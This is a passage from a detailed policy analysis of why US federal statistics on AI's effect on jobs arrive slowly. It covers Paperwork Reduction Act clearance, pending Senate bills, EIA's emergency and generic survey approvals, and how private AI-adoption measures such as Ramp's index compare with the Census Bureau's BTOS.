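If the Bureau had processed and published the supplement in two weeks, as it does its regular BTOS results, the figures would have come out on 22 February instead of 7 May. That would have saved 74 days, more than the 61 that Mechanick's single comment period would take off the legal minimum. A longer questionnaire does need more checking, and some of the checks protect confidentiality, so the law may account for part of the 74 days. The known dates do not show how much of the processing time was spent on checks,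 analysis, or waiting for a release date.

Clearance also delays only the first result, because once OMB approves a question, the Bureau can repeat it every two weeks for up to three years. The speed of BTOS therefore shows that the law does little to slow established questions, but it doesn't show how much the law slows new ones.

A larger budget would not give BLS access to tax data or the Census Bureau access to the New Hires directory. The law causes nearly all the delay for those records, and the delay will last until Congress acts. Response rates also depend partly on the law. Firms are required to answer the Annual Business Survey but not BTOS. Making BTOS compulsory would probably raise its response rate, but pursuing the firms that ignored it would take time.

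### The dispute over adding AI questions to JOLTS

Whether to ask about AI in JOLTS is mainly a question of design. BTOS can show that AI raised or lowered employment at some firms, but not by how many jobs. JOLTS already counts hires, resignations and layoffs every month. Goldschlag argues that if BLS also asked employers whether they use AI, it could compare turnover at users and non-users almost in real time. He would also consider asking how many hires and departures were due to AI, if testing showed that employers could answer, though he expects those answers to be useful only in the short run.

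The Foundation for American Innovation would give AI questions on JOLTS a low priority and focus on enhanced wage records instead. But its concern about extra work for businesses is mostly with the nine senators' proposal to collect workers' occupations and pay, and applies much less to one yes-or-no question about AI use. The foundation acknowledges that wage records will not directly measure AI use, so they would not replace that question.

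The foundation's point about the small sample is a better argument against asking for a count of AI layoffs. If 18 percent of the roughly 7,500 workplaces that respond to JOLTS used AI, the survey would include about 1,350 AI users. About 2 percent of AI users in BTOS say AI has reduced their employment, which would be about 27 workplaces in JOLTS. With so few answers, one large employer could double the national estimate.

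Comparing users with non-users is more practical. If a fifth of the non-users laid someone off in a given month, a difference of about 2.5 percentage points between 1,350 users and 6,150 non-users would be enough to stand out from chance. Such a gap would not prove that AI caused it, but BLS could check every month whether it was growing. On these numbers, the yes-or-no question seems worth adding, but the count does not.

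### Surveys that no statute requires

An agency can have the power to run a survey without a duty to continue it. *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026*, a summary from Senator Kelly's office, warns that some of the most important labour surveys lack express statutory authority, which leaves them vulnerable. BLS can still run them under its general power to collect labour statistics. The lack of a mandate therefore does not delay a survey, but it makes it easier to shrink or drop when money is short.

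Kelly and two Republicans, Jim Banks and Todd Young, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency Act* (AI DATA Act, S. 4742) on 10 June 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its health, education and labour committee. The table lists the bill's main provisions.

| Provision | Barrier it would remove | Barrier it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly turnover survey, with data by industry, occupation and area | JOLTS has no express mandate | Small sample, and more work for employers |
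| A time-use survey that covers digital tools at work | BLS could drop its AI questions after 2028 | Clearance for new questions |
| Surveys that follow people for years, with a new group every ten years | No fixed schedule for new groups | The cost, and the years before results appear |
| BTOS questions on AI and jobs, with quarterly results, for ten years | Gaps between AI supplements | Low response, and employers' difficulty in identifying AI's effects |
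| A yearly report combining BTOS, BLS and other federal data, for ten years | No agency has a duty to combine them | Limits on linking individual records |
| Permission to appropriate "such sums as may be necessary" | No specific authorisation for this spending | Congress must still provide the money |

The bill would not change the PRA. Its first provision calls for turnover grouped by occupation, which seems to require BLS to ask employers about occupations, and both Goldschlag and the foundation oppose that. The bill also might not bring back monthly state figures, because BLS already publishes JOLTS results for large regions and might argue that these satisfy the requirement for data by area.

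The mandate for long-term surveys may come too late for the next group of young people to be surveyed. Interviews start in 2027, and the Foundation for American Innovation wrote in June 2026 that BLS was already designing the questionnaire. The foundation has drafted questions that BLS could add without a new law, including one on whether an employer requires, encourages or forbids the use of generative AI.

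### The AI Workforce PREPARE Act

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (S. 3339) focuses on expertise and planning. Senator Banks introduced it in the U.S. Senate in December 2025 with one other Republican and two Democrats.

The bill would start with a consultation. The Labor Department would have 45 days to request comments and would accept them for 60 days. It would hold a workshop within 180 days of enactment and, no more than 45 days later, send Congress a list of at least five datasets, metrics or analyses worth producing within two years. The consultation would help the department choose what to measure, but it could add to the delay. If the department took all the time allowed, the list would arrive about 225 days after enactment. A survey question based on the list would then need at least 91 days for clearance, since general comments on the bill would probably not count as comments on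 specific questions. Employers or workers might not see the question until more than ten months after enactment.

To ease the shortage of expertise, the Labor Department could hire up to 20 specialists outside the normal hiring rules, for two years, extendable to a total of four. The bill authorises $6 million over five years for this, or $60,000 a year per post if all 20 were filled throughout, which is well below what experienced AI specialists earn. None of the posts would go to the Census Bureau, which runs BTOS.

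The bill would also require the department to have an AI Workforce Research Hub, which it has since set up. The requirement would make the hub harder to close for four years, but the bill authorises no extra money for it. The department could pay for it with research funds meant for other purposes, including BLS research funds, so a larger hub could leave less money for surveys.

The *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), a bill in AGORA's database of AI laws, would create a pilot project to track how workers move between occupations. The Labor Department would choose at least 15 occupations, and the Census Bureau would have to publish the first figures within 18 months, in more detail than it publishes now. But the Bureau could use only "lawfully available" sources, so the tax code and the New Hires statute would still apply. After the first release, it would have to publish figures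 for only one quarter a year, which is too little for early warning.

The bill's remaining measures would add AI questions to federal surveys, encourage companies to share data, and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. They address the lack of a mandate to ask about AI, but not the need for clearance or the difficulty of identifying why a job disappeared. The provisions may also advance as part of a broader bill, since *The Great American AI Act*, a House discussion draft from Representative Obernolte's office, has sections with many of the same titles.

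### What the SCSP–NVIDIA task force recommended

SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, which the task force published in December 2026, makes 19 recommendations, and only one is about data. It proposes an AI Labor Market Data Partnership, which the Labor Department would lead and BLS would run. The partnership would combine data from industry, states and educational institutions to produce continuous indicators of AI adoption, hiring, wages and changes in work.

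The Labor Department's hub already collects data from companies, and its founding partners include NVIDIA and SCSP. The main advantage of the new proposal is that BLS could receive the data under its usual confidentiality pledge.

The task force wants the partnership to link datasets "where technically feasible", but for several of the most useful links, the law is a bigger obstacle than the technology. BLS would still have no access to tax data, and states would have to agree to any new use of their wage records. The partnership would also need money and staff, and EconoTimes notes that the recommendations have no confirmed government funding.

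Delays would matter more under another of the task force's proposals, to set labour-market thresholds in advance and expand support for workers when the figures cross them. Suppose the trigger were a fall in young people's employment in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. If employers cut jobs in January 2027, the national figures would not show it until around the end of December. By then, workers who lost their jobs in January would have used up the 26 weeks of unemployment benefits that most states offer. Faster clearance would not shorten this delay, because the indicators require no new questions.

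But the task force also thinks AI may change the tasks within jobs while leaving the number of jobs much the same. In that case, a trigger based on employment would never go off. To detect the change, an agency would have to ask workers or employers new questions, and it would need clearance first.

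## Do emergency and generic approvals work?

An agency with new questions can sometimes avoid the two rounds of public comment that ordinary clearance requires. The Paperwork Reduction Act (PRA) provides for emergency clearance, which can come within days but soon expires. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also grants generic clearance, a single approval for a series of small studies. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical agency, used emergency clearance for a survey of cryptocurrency miners in 2024 and generic clearance for a survey of data centres in 2026. Both surveys were about electricity, but a survey on AI and jobs would face the same legal tests.

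### What counts as an emergency

OMB's rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Emergency processing*, sets two conditions for every request. The agency must state in writing that it needs the information before ordinary clearance could finish, and that the information is essential to its mission. It must also show that it can't reasonably use ordinary clearance, for at least one of these reasons:

- waiting is reasonably likely to cause public harm;
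- an unanticipated event has occurred;
- waiting is reasonably likely to prevent or disrupt the collection, or to make the agency miss a deadline set by a statute or a court.

The agency also has to take all practicable steps to consult the public about keeping the burden low, and to announce its request in the Federal Register unless OMB waives the notice. An agency that meets these conditions skips both comment periods, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* explains.

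The U.S. Code limits an emergency collection to 180 days from the day OMB receives the request. The limit was 90 days until Congress doubled it in 1996, according to the notes to the U.S. Code, and OMB's rule still has the old limit. An agency that wants to continue the collection after 180 days needs ordinary clearance, which takes at least 91 days. It therefore has to publish its first notice within about 89 days of its emergency request or risk a gap in collection.

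### The survey of cryptocurrency miners

Cryptocurrency miners run thousands of computers around the clock to verify transactions and earn new coins. In early 2024 EIA estimated that they used as much as 2.2 percent of US electricity, but it knew of no authoritative data. EIA's request to OMB of 24 January, *Cryptocurrency Mining Facilities* (2024), relied on the public-harm ground. Bitcoin's price had risen by about half in three months, which encouraged more mining, and a cold snap had pushed up electricity demand. EIA thought the combination could strain the grid and raise prices, as had happened in Plattsburgh, New York, in 2018. But it admitted that it could not "quantitatively assess the likelihood of public harm".

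OMB approved the survey two days later. EIA sent a 26-page form to 82 companies, with the first answers due on 23 February and more due every month. Companies had to respond or risk a civil penalty of up to $12,937 a day.

On 22 February the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and Riot Platforms, a bitcoin mining company, sued in a federal court in Waco, Texas. The table lists the main objections in their *Verified Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024).

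| Miners' objection | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| There was no real emergency | EIA could not estimate the likelihood of harm, and in April 2023 the energy secretary had told senators she hoped to launch a survey "sometime in 2024" |
| EIA did not consult miners | Its request describes talks with federal agencies but none with miners |
| EIA gave no advance notice | It told OMB that it would publish a notice after approval |
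| The approval was too long | It ran for 189 days, nine more than the statute allows |
| EIA understated the work | It estimated half an hour a month, but Riot had already spent more than 40 hours |
| The survey would expose trade secrets | EIA could release most answers under the company's name |

EIA's timetable also weakened its case for emergency clearance. In its *Supporting Statement*, EIA planned to collect data until the end of July and publish the results in the second half of the year, long after the cold snap. If it had published a first notice on 24 January instead of claiming an emergency, OMB could have approved the survey on 24 April, so emergency clearance saved three months. EIA also planned to describe only the companies in its sample rather than produce national figures, because it could not define the whole population of miners well enough to estimate their total use.

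The day after the miners sued, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas barred EIA from collecting the survey data for 14 days and ordered it to sequester any answers it already had (*Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2024). EIA had offered not to enforce the survey until 25 March, but the court wanted a commitment it could enforce. The judge thought EIA's facts probably fell "far short" of justifying an emergency request, and called the half-hour estimate "extremely inaccurate, if not grossly misleading".

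This was a preliminary ruling that the miners were likely to win. The court mentioned only public harm as a ground for emergency clearance, although OMB's rule has three. The omission did not matter here because EIA had claimed only public harm. But the order is a poor guide to how a court would treat an agency that relied instead on an unanticipated event.

EIA withdrew the survey on 26 February, 33 days after requesting approval. In the *Notice of Agreement* (2024) between the Texas Blockchain Council and the Department of Energy, EIA agreed to destroy every answer it had received, publish a new notice with 60 days for comment, and use ordinary clearance for any later survey of miners. The government paid $2,199.45 in legal costs and admitted no wrongdoing. That July, Utility Dive reported that EIA planned to publish the new notice within the quarter. EIA's estimate of miners' share of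 US electricity still ranged from 0.6 to 2.3 percent.

### Generic clearance and the data-centre pilots

Generic clearance suits studies whose purpose OMB can judge before the agency settles the details. The agency takes the general plan through both comment periods once. After that, it sends OMB a short description of each study, with no further public notice. OMB reserves this route mostly for voluntary, uncontroversial requests that take people little time, such as tests of draft questionnaires, focus groups and customer surveys. OMB aims to respond within five business days to requests under a fast-track version, which covers feedback on government services. Other generic requests usually take days or weeks.

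One approval can cover very different studies. The Census Bureau's *Generic Clearance for Questionnaire Pretesting Research* includes interviews about an AI supplement to its BTOS business survey, along with tests of envelope designs and a flyer on food-benefit fraud.

EIA used its own generic clearance for three pilot studies of data centres, which it announced on 25 March (EIA, 2026). It asked 196 companies to report on the energy use of at least one data centre each. It sent a web questionnaire to companies in Texas and Washington State, and interviewed those in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, in person. The questions covered electricity consumption, energy sources, cooling, servers and the site.

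EIA (2026) told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter on 9 April that its generic clearance required the pilots to be voluntary. EIA could use the answers in research reports, but they would not be official statistics. It planned a second round in at least three more states by 30 September, followed by a compulsory national survey under ordinary clearance.

*Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026) objected that the pilots were voluntary, covered only a fraction of data centres and required data on just one site per company. These limits would be a serious flaw in a national estimate, but EIA was mainly testing which questions companies could answer well. Tristan Abbey, the head of EIA, told Reuters (Kearney) that the early studies would build "a patchwork quilt" of information before the main survey.

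A better reason to doubt the voluntary approach was EIA's 2024 statement to OMB that an earlier voluntary attempt to get data from data centres, through its survey of commercial buildings, was "ineffective". Even companies that cooperated with the pilots might have skewed the results, since they had a reason to pick an efficient site if they could choose which one to report on.

EIA published the first notice for the national survey on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the survey would run once a year from 2027 and cover the roughly 1,400 data centres with a computing capacity of at least one megawatt. The notice does not specify whether answering would be compulsory, although EIA told Warren in April that it would be. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots.

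Comments on the data centre survey close on 26 January 2027, so OMB could approve it on 26 February at the earliest. EIA took 85 days between the two notices for its new manufacturing survey. It published the first, *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, on 9 February 2026 and the second (EIA 2026) on 5 May. At that pace, the second notice for data centres would appear around 20 February 2027, and OMB could approve the survey from 22 March.

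EIA may soon get some of the same information from electricity suppliers. The Taiwanese news service 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), reports that on 1 December Congress passed a bill directing EIA to add computing sites to an existing annual form on the electricity industry.

The new data-centre survey avoids two of the problems that miners complained about. EIA now estimates that each response will take almost nine hours, rather than half an hour, and it will publish only totals, under the statistical confidentiality law CIPSEA. EIA might have made both changes without any pilots, because the 2024 lawsuit had already exposed the problems.

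The pilots also didn't have to delay the national survey as much as they did. EIA waited 247 days from the start of the pilots to publish its first notice. The Census Bureau tested its AI questions while comment periods were running and sent OMB the final wording afterwards. If EIA had published its notice on the day the pilots began, OMB could have approved the survey as early as 24 June 2026. This would have worked only if any changes from the pilots were small, since a major redesign would have needed new comments.

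### The pandemic surveys of 2020

The Census Bureau had much more success with emergency clearance in 2020. Its Household Pulse Survey began on 23 April, about six weeks after the president declared a national emergency, and its Small Business Pulse Survey began three days later. Both produced results in May. If the Bureau had published a first notice on 23 April instead, it could not have sent out any questions until 23 July. By then the household survey's first phase of twelve weekly rounds had ended.

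The Bureau had two legal advantages over EIA. A pandemic is clearly an unanticipated event, and the Bureau's survey was voluntary. Households that disliked the questions could ignore the email, so they had less reason to sue than mining companies facing daily fines.

But only 1.3 to 3.8 percent of the households contacted in the early rounds completed the survey, compared with roughly a quarter of small businesses. The household survey still collected tens of thousands of responses each round, which made its estimates look precise. In May 2021 it overstated the share of adults who had received a COVID-19 vaccine by about 14 percentage points, apparently because people willing to answer an online government survey were more likely to get vaccinated. They may also be more likely to use AI, so a quick survey of workers could overstate adoption.

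The household survey moved to ordinary clearance in the autumn of 2020. The small business survey ended in April 2022, and BTOS replaced it that July. BTOS added larger firms but kept a short online form and a sample divided into panels that take turns answering. The Bureau keeps some questions the same from round to round and can change others or add a supplement on a new subject. This design let the Bureau start asking about AI in 2023 without building a new survey.

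The AI supplement of 2025–26 went through ordinary clearance, and its testing went through generic clearance. It took 332 days to get from the first notice to the first questionnaires, but the Bureau already had a sample and collection system to use, partly because of the emergency surveys of 2020.

### What the faster routes cost

The cases show what agencies gave up for speed, but not the effect of clearance alone, because they differ in several other ways.

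| Survey and route | Wait before the first questions | Answering | Coverage | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency miners, 2024: emergency | About a week after the request | Compulsory | 82 known companies; no national estimate | Withdrawn; EIA agreed to destroy the data |
| Household Pulse Survey, 2020: emergency | Days | Voluntary | National, but at most 3.8 percent responded in early rounds | Moved to ordinary clearance |
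| Data-centre pilots, 2026: generic | No new public notices | Voluntary | 196 companies in three areas | No results published by late November 2026 |
| BTOS AI supplement, 2025–26: ordinary, with generic testing | 332 days after the first notice | Voluntary | National; 10 to 15 percent respond | Published in May 2026 |
| National data-centre survey: ordinary | At least 91 days after the first notice | Compulsory, according to EIA's April plan | About 1,400 data centres | Comments open until 26 January 2027 |

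Emergency clearance carries the most legal risk when answering is compulsory. The Texas court based its finding of harm partly on the cost of complying and the threat of penalties, neither of which would apply to a voluntary survey. But compulsory surveys usually get more answers, so an agency that makes its survey voluntary to avoid a lawsuit may get less representative results. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, has nonetheless kept collecting compulsory crash reports that began under emergency clearance.

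A failed emergency request can also take longer than ordinary clearance. Ordinary clearance would have delayed EIA's survey of miners by at least 91 days. The lawsuit forced EIA to start again with a new notice, which it was still planning in July 2024. Even a notice on 1 July would have put it 159 days behind an ordinary process that began on 24 January. On those numbers, an emergency request saves time on average only if the agency has at least a 64 percent chance of surviving a legal challenge. The figure would be lower for an agency that could restart sooner, but it doesn't count the answers EIA had collected and lost.

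### Could job losses count as an emergency?

A gradual loss of jobs to AI would not fit OMB's tests well. Economists and politicians have discussed the possibility for years, so an agency could hardly call it unanticipated. Public harm would be easier to argue, but the harm has to result from waiting for ordinary clearance. The agency might need to show that Congress had to make a decision within a few months, such as whether to extend unemployment benefits, and would make it better with the survey's results. The latest BTOS supplement took 171 days from the first questionnaires to publication, so its results would have come too late even with emergency clearance. The agency would have a stronger argument if it wanted to ask only a few questions and could publish the results in two weeks.

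The third ground looks more promising. If employers are about to install AI systems, an agency has to survey their staff's current work before it changes. Congress could also set a survey deadline that the agency would miss under ordinary clearance. Such a deadline would leave OMB's review in place, unlike a full exemption from the PRA.

EIA made a broader argument in February 2026, when it requested emergency clearance to collect records on backup generators, many of which are at data centres. EIA's *Backup Generator Data Integration* (2026) claimed all three grounds, although electricity demand had been growing for several years. It cited an executive order on the "unprecedented surge" in demand and 36 emergency orders the Energy Department had issued since January 2025, compared with one in each of the two previous years. It also cited a legal deadline, missed more than two years earlier,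 for expanding EIA's survey of commercial buildings. The deadline is a weak argument, because the rule covers deadlines that an agency would miss by waiting. But the emergency orders were much better evidence than a rise in the price of bitcoin.

The Labor Department has no similar series of emergency orders about AI and jobs. It would have a better case for emergency approval after a sudden change, such as a jump in unemployment claims from one occupation in a single month. EIA's earlier emergency surveys responded to sudden events such as the 1991 war with Iraq, when it tracked daily petrol prices, and Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when it checked fuel supplies around New York.

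EIA also chose respondents who had little reason to sue. It asked 56 state and territorial offices that issue air-pollution permits about companies' generators, rather than asking the companies themselves. Most of the information was already public, and EIA expected each office to spend about five hours on the request. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could similarly ask state unemployment offices for monthly totals of claims by occupation. The totals would miss young people who never found a first job, and some states may lack usable occupation data. But the offices could use existing records, whereas a compulsory emergency survey would require employers to judge which layoffs AI had caused and give them a reason to challenge it in court.

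## Can private figures stand in for official ones?

A government that can't get a survey cleared in time can still use figures that companies and academics publish. These need no clearance, and some come out every month. But they vary widely. Goldschlag found that estimates of the share of US firms using AI in 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 percent.

### Adoption rates for US firms

The 78 percent comes from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Across the four countries, 69 percent of firms used AI.

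In February 2026, AI adoption was 18 percent in the Census Bureau's BTOS survey and 48 percent in Ramp's spending index. The BTOS figure rose to 24.6 percent for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the Census data. Ramp's index rose to 56.8 percent in October, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* by Ara Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist. *AI adoption in 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026), compares both with a worldwide survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which gives the highest figure of the three.

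| Measure | Population | What counts as use | February 2026 or nearest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | National sample of US employers | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% | 24.6% (21 September to 4 October 2026) |
| Ramp index | Over 85,000 US businesses that pay bills through Ramp | A payment for an AI product or service during the month | 48% | 56.8% (October 2026) |
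| Executive survey | Senior executives at US firms | Any AI-related technology, from language models to robots | 78% (2025) | No later round; paper revised March 2026 |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | None | Nearly 90% (May to June 2026) |

### Who the figures cover

BTOS counts each firm once, so small firms dominate its rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. The gap was even wider in 2021, when 4.8 percent of all businesses used AI, compared with 44.2 percent of those with at least 25,000 employees, according to the AEA Committee on Economic Statistics. A survey that leans towards large companies will therefore show high adoption even if every answer is correct. In McKinsey's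 survey, more than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) also acknowledges that Ramp's customers tend to be "more tech-forward" than typical US businesses, yet it announces that over half of US businesses now pay for AI. The table shows how a tilt towards technology affects a national rate. The adoption rates are Ramp's for March 2026, and both columns of shares are invented.

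| Sector | Adoption among Ramp's customers | Share of customers (invented) | Share of all firms (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 77% | 25% | 5% |
| Finance | 68% | 10% | 10% |
| Manufacturing | 52% | 10% | 5% |
| Retail | 44% | 15% | 20% |
| Health care | 36% | 10% | 20% |
| Construction | 35% | 15% | 20% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 28% | 15% | 20% |
| Overall adoption rate | | 51% | 42% |

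With a quarter of its customers in technology, the company would report that 51 percent of businesses pay for AI, close to the 50.4 percent that Ramp published. Reweighting the same data to match the national mix of firms would lower the figure to 42 percent.

That is still more than twice the BTOS figure for the time, 18.9 percent. No other mix of these sectors would bring it down to the BTOS figure, because even hotels and restaurants, the lowest sector, had a rate of 28 percent. Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than the mix of sectors. A restaurant that manages its spending through a financial software company is probably more likely to buy AI than one that doesn't.

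The Census Bureau could measure this if Ramp gave it a customer list under a data-sharing agreement. The BTOS sample includes 1.2 million of the roughly six million US employers, or about one in five, so about 17,000 of Ramp's 85,000 businesses should be in it. At the usual response rate, about 1,700 to 2,600 of them would have answered. If half of those reported using AI, Ramp's customers would be unusual, but if only a fifth did, the two measures must be counting different things.

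### What counts as use, and over what period

Payments are an imperfect measure of AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) explains that Ramp's data miss free tools and AI features built into other software. They also count subscriptions that nobody uses. Ramp argues that actual adoption is probably even higher than its index. This may be true of its own customers, but it isn't evidence about other businesses.

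The 56.8 percent also doesn't show how much firms use AI, because a firm that makes a single payment counts the same as one that spends heavily. In October 2026 the median firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1 percent spent a median of about $10,200. The spending figures are more useful for studying AI's effect on jobs, because a few chatbot subscriptions are unlikely to change a firm's hiring.

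The executive survey's definition is very broad, since it includes robotics and autonomous vehicles. When Yotzov and colleagues asked US executives specifically about language models for generating text, the figure fell from 78 to 54 percent, which is still three times the BTOS rate. Some of the remaining gap may depend on who fills in the form. A chief financial officer may know about software that a junior employee answering a Census questionnaire does not, although Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about whether this matters. The U.S. Census Bureau does not edit BTOS answers, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*, so it would not correct a junior employee's mistake.

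The time window matters less. BTOS covers the past two weeks, so it would count about half of the firms that use AI once a month. Even if every AI user in BTOS were such a firm, the monthly rate would be at most 36 percent, well below Ramp's 48. Many firms use AI every day, so the actual correction would be much smaller.

Comparing surveys of firms and workers suggests that BTOS misses some AI use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that about 41 percent of respondents to a national survey of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025. Firms that reported using AI employed only about 32 percent of workers. Even if all of those workers used it, around 9 percent of workers would have been using AI at firms that did not report it. The comparison is rough because the two surveys cover somewhat different workers, but it suggests that some managers don't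 know their staff are using AI.

### The change of wording in BTOS

In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped limiting its question to AI used in producing goods or services, and measured adoption rose from about 10 to 17 percent. The new wording raised the figure by more than it had grown in two years under the old wording.

Both figures were correct. A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements, but not to make bread, could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in November. Treating the two answers as a trend would be a mistake. The break affected large firms most. Willison calculates that about 12 percent of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in September 2025, and about 30 percent did by February 2026.

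The old series had already misled people. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show AI adoption falling at large companies. In Willison's reconstruction, these companies' adoption rate fell from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. The drop may have been chance, or the question may no longer have matched how companies used AI. It was weak evidence that they were giving up AI, and their rate rose steadily during 2026 under the broader question.

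The "Super Intelligence" wording of October 2026 may cause another break. The Bureau changed both the name and the examples in the question, so the two effects will be hard to separate. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that more firms chose "do not know" after the change. If some of them would previously have said yes, measured adoption will be too low. Each firm receives the survey every twelve weeks, so the Bureau could check this by counting how many firms switched from "yes" to "do not know" between one questionnaire and the next.

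Private data series can also become inconsistent over time, and outsiders have less chance of finding out why. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced changes to the company's method but did not explain how much they moved the overall rate. TechInformed reported that the index stood at 56 percent in July 2026, yet the monthly gains that Kharazian gives imply about 55 percent in August. Either adoption fell slightly or Ramp revised its earlier figures. The Census Bureau, by contrast, publishes its questionnaires, so anyone can see which words changed and when.

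Ramp also announced that it would focus less on the share of businesses using AI, which it described as "rapidly approaching 100%". At October's pace of one percentage point a month, its index would take another three and a half years to reach 100%. A company can reasonably decide that spending is more interesting than adoption, but people who rely on the 14 Ramp series that the St. Louis Fed added to its public data service in 2026 have no say in such decisions.

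Despite these problems, Ramp and BTOS both show that adoption rose during 2026. Ramp's data is useful for tracking monthly changes among firms like its customers and for seeing which AI companies they pay, but it is a poor guide to how many US firms use AI.

### The evidence on young workers

Private data have had more influence on the debate about jobs. In the best-known result, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used ADP's payroll records to find a 16 percent relative fall in employment among AI-exposed workers aged 22 to 25. They controlled for shocks to each employer, so the result can't simply reflect companies that were cutting jobs of every kind.

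A relative fall in employment does not show how many jobs were lost. If employment among less exposed young workers had grown by 10 percent, a 16 percent relative fall would mean about 8 percent of the exposed jobs had disappeared. ADP's clients may also differ from other employers.

Studies based on the Current Population Survey have had mixed results. Goldschlag and a co-author found little evidence that employment outcomes varied with exposure to AI. Dominski and Lee linked exposure to lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours. Gimbel and colleagues looked for unusual shifts in the mix of occupations across the whole workforce and found no significant change.

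The ADP result and the studies that found little effect can both be right. Suppose exposed workers aged 22 to 25 make up 2 percent of all employees. If 16 percent of them lost their jobs, total employment would fall by about 0.3 percent, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. The household survey is better at ruling out a large effect across the economy than a severe one among beginners.

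The timing is a more serious problem for blaming AI, because Frank and colleagues and Iscenko and Curto Millet both found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT came out. AI could have made the decline worse, but ChatGPT can't have started it. Controlling for each employer's fortunes doesn't rule out other causes either. If higher interest rates made companies everywhere postpone hiring junior programmers while keeping their other staff, the ADP data would show a similar pattern. Ozimek and Goldschlag also found recent weakness among young workers without degrees, which suggests that something broader than AI was affecting the young.

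Other work supports the ADP finding. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that firms advertising for people to integrate generative AI reduced junior hiring. Information was the only BTOS sector where fewer than 92 percent of firms said AI had not changed their headcount, according to Tabarrok.

Two studies from 2026 point in opposite directions. In June, Ramp and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs linked AI spending to employment records at more than 21,000 US firms. Goldschlag wants the Census Bureau to make this kind of link between AI use and workforce records, but the two private companies did it first. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10 percent, and that entry-level hiring rose too.

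Their result is hard to apply to the whole economy. Ramp's customers are unusual, and a successful firm can afford both more staff and more software. Ramp's spring report found that the heaviest AI spenders had more than doubled their revenue since ChatGPT's release, while businesses that spent nothing on AI grew by 15 percent. Ramp adds that the two groups had grown at similar rates before ChatGPT, which makes the comparison fairer but does not show that AI caused the difference. Adopters may also grow by taking customers from their rivals. If an accounting firm that adopts AI goes from 100 to 110 employees and a competitor that lost clients to it goes from 100 to 85, AI adoption appears to raise employment even though the industry has lost five jobs.

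*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports on the second study, which appeared in November. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, calculated that the US had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if pre-pandemic growth had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off, but caution that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also be responsible.

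The fall of 700,000 was measured, but the shortfall of 1.5 million is an estimate that depends on what would have happened without AI. The researchers assumed that the growth from 2005 to 2019 would have continued to the present, which gives 33.4 million white-collar jobs instead of the actual 31.9 million. If growth would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year slower anyway, perhaps because companies already had enough office staff, there would be no shortfall. Better data on AI use would not remove this uncertainty, because nobody can observe how the economy would have developed without AI.

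### What AI developers can see

AI developers' logs contain details that surveys and payroll records lack. BTOS can show that 44 percent of the firms using AI use it to augment workers and 10 percent to replace tasks, but a developer can see which tasks are involved and whether people hand over a whole task or work through it with the software.

Anthropic's first Economic Index, published in 2025, sorted conversations with its Claude models by occupational task. Software development and writing made up about half of all use, but 36 percent of occupations had AI use in at least a quarter of their tasks. To get similar detail from a survey, an agency would have to ask people to remember and describe everything they had typed into a chatbot.

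OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) reports that non-work messages grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of the total. (Goldschlag's summary gives these as the figures for work messages instead.) The study covered only consumer accounts, so it left out employees using ChatGPT through a company subscription. Using it to measure AI at work would therefore underestimate the share of AI use that is for work.

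Each developer sees only its own users, and that group changes. Ramp reported that the share of its business customers paying Anthropic rose from 30.6 percent in March 2026 to 44.8 percent in October, though changes to Ramp's method may explain part of the increase. If the new customers included a larger share of hospitals and a smaller share of software companies than the existing ones, the share of Claude conversations about coding would fall even if no programmer used Claude less. Developers could reduce the problem by following a fixed group of users, but they would still miss people who switched to a competitor.

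The logs also can't show what happened after a conversation. A request to draft a contract might come from a lawyer, a law student or a tenant, and the user might throw the draft away. Developers therefore can't tell from their logs alone whether AI saved a law firm any time, let alone whether the firm hired fewer paralegals.

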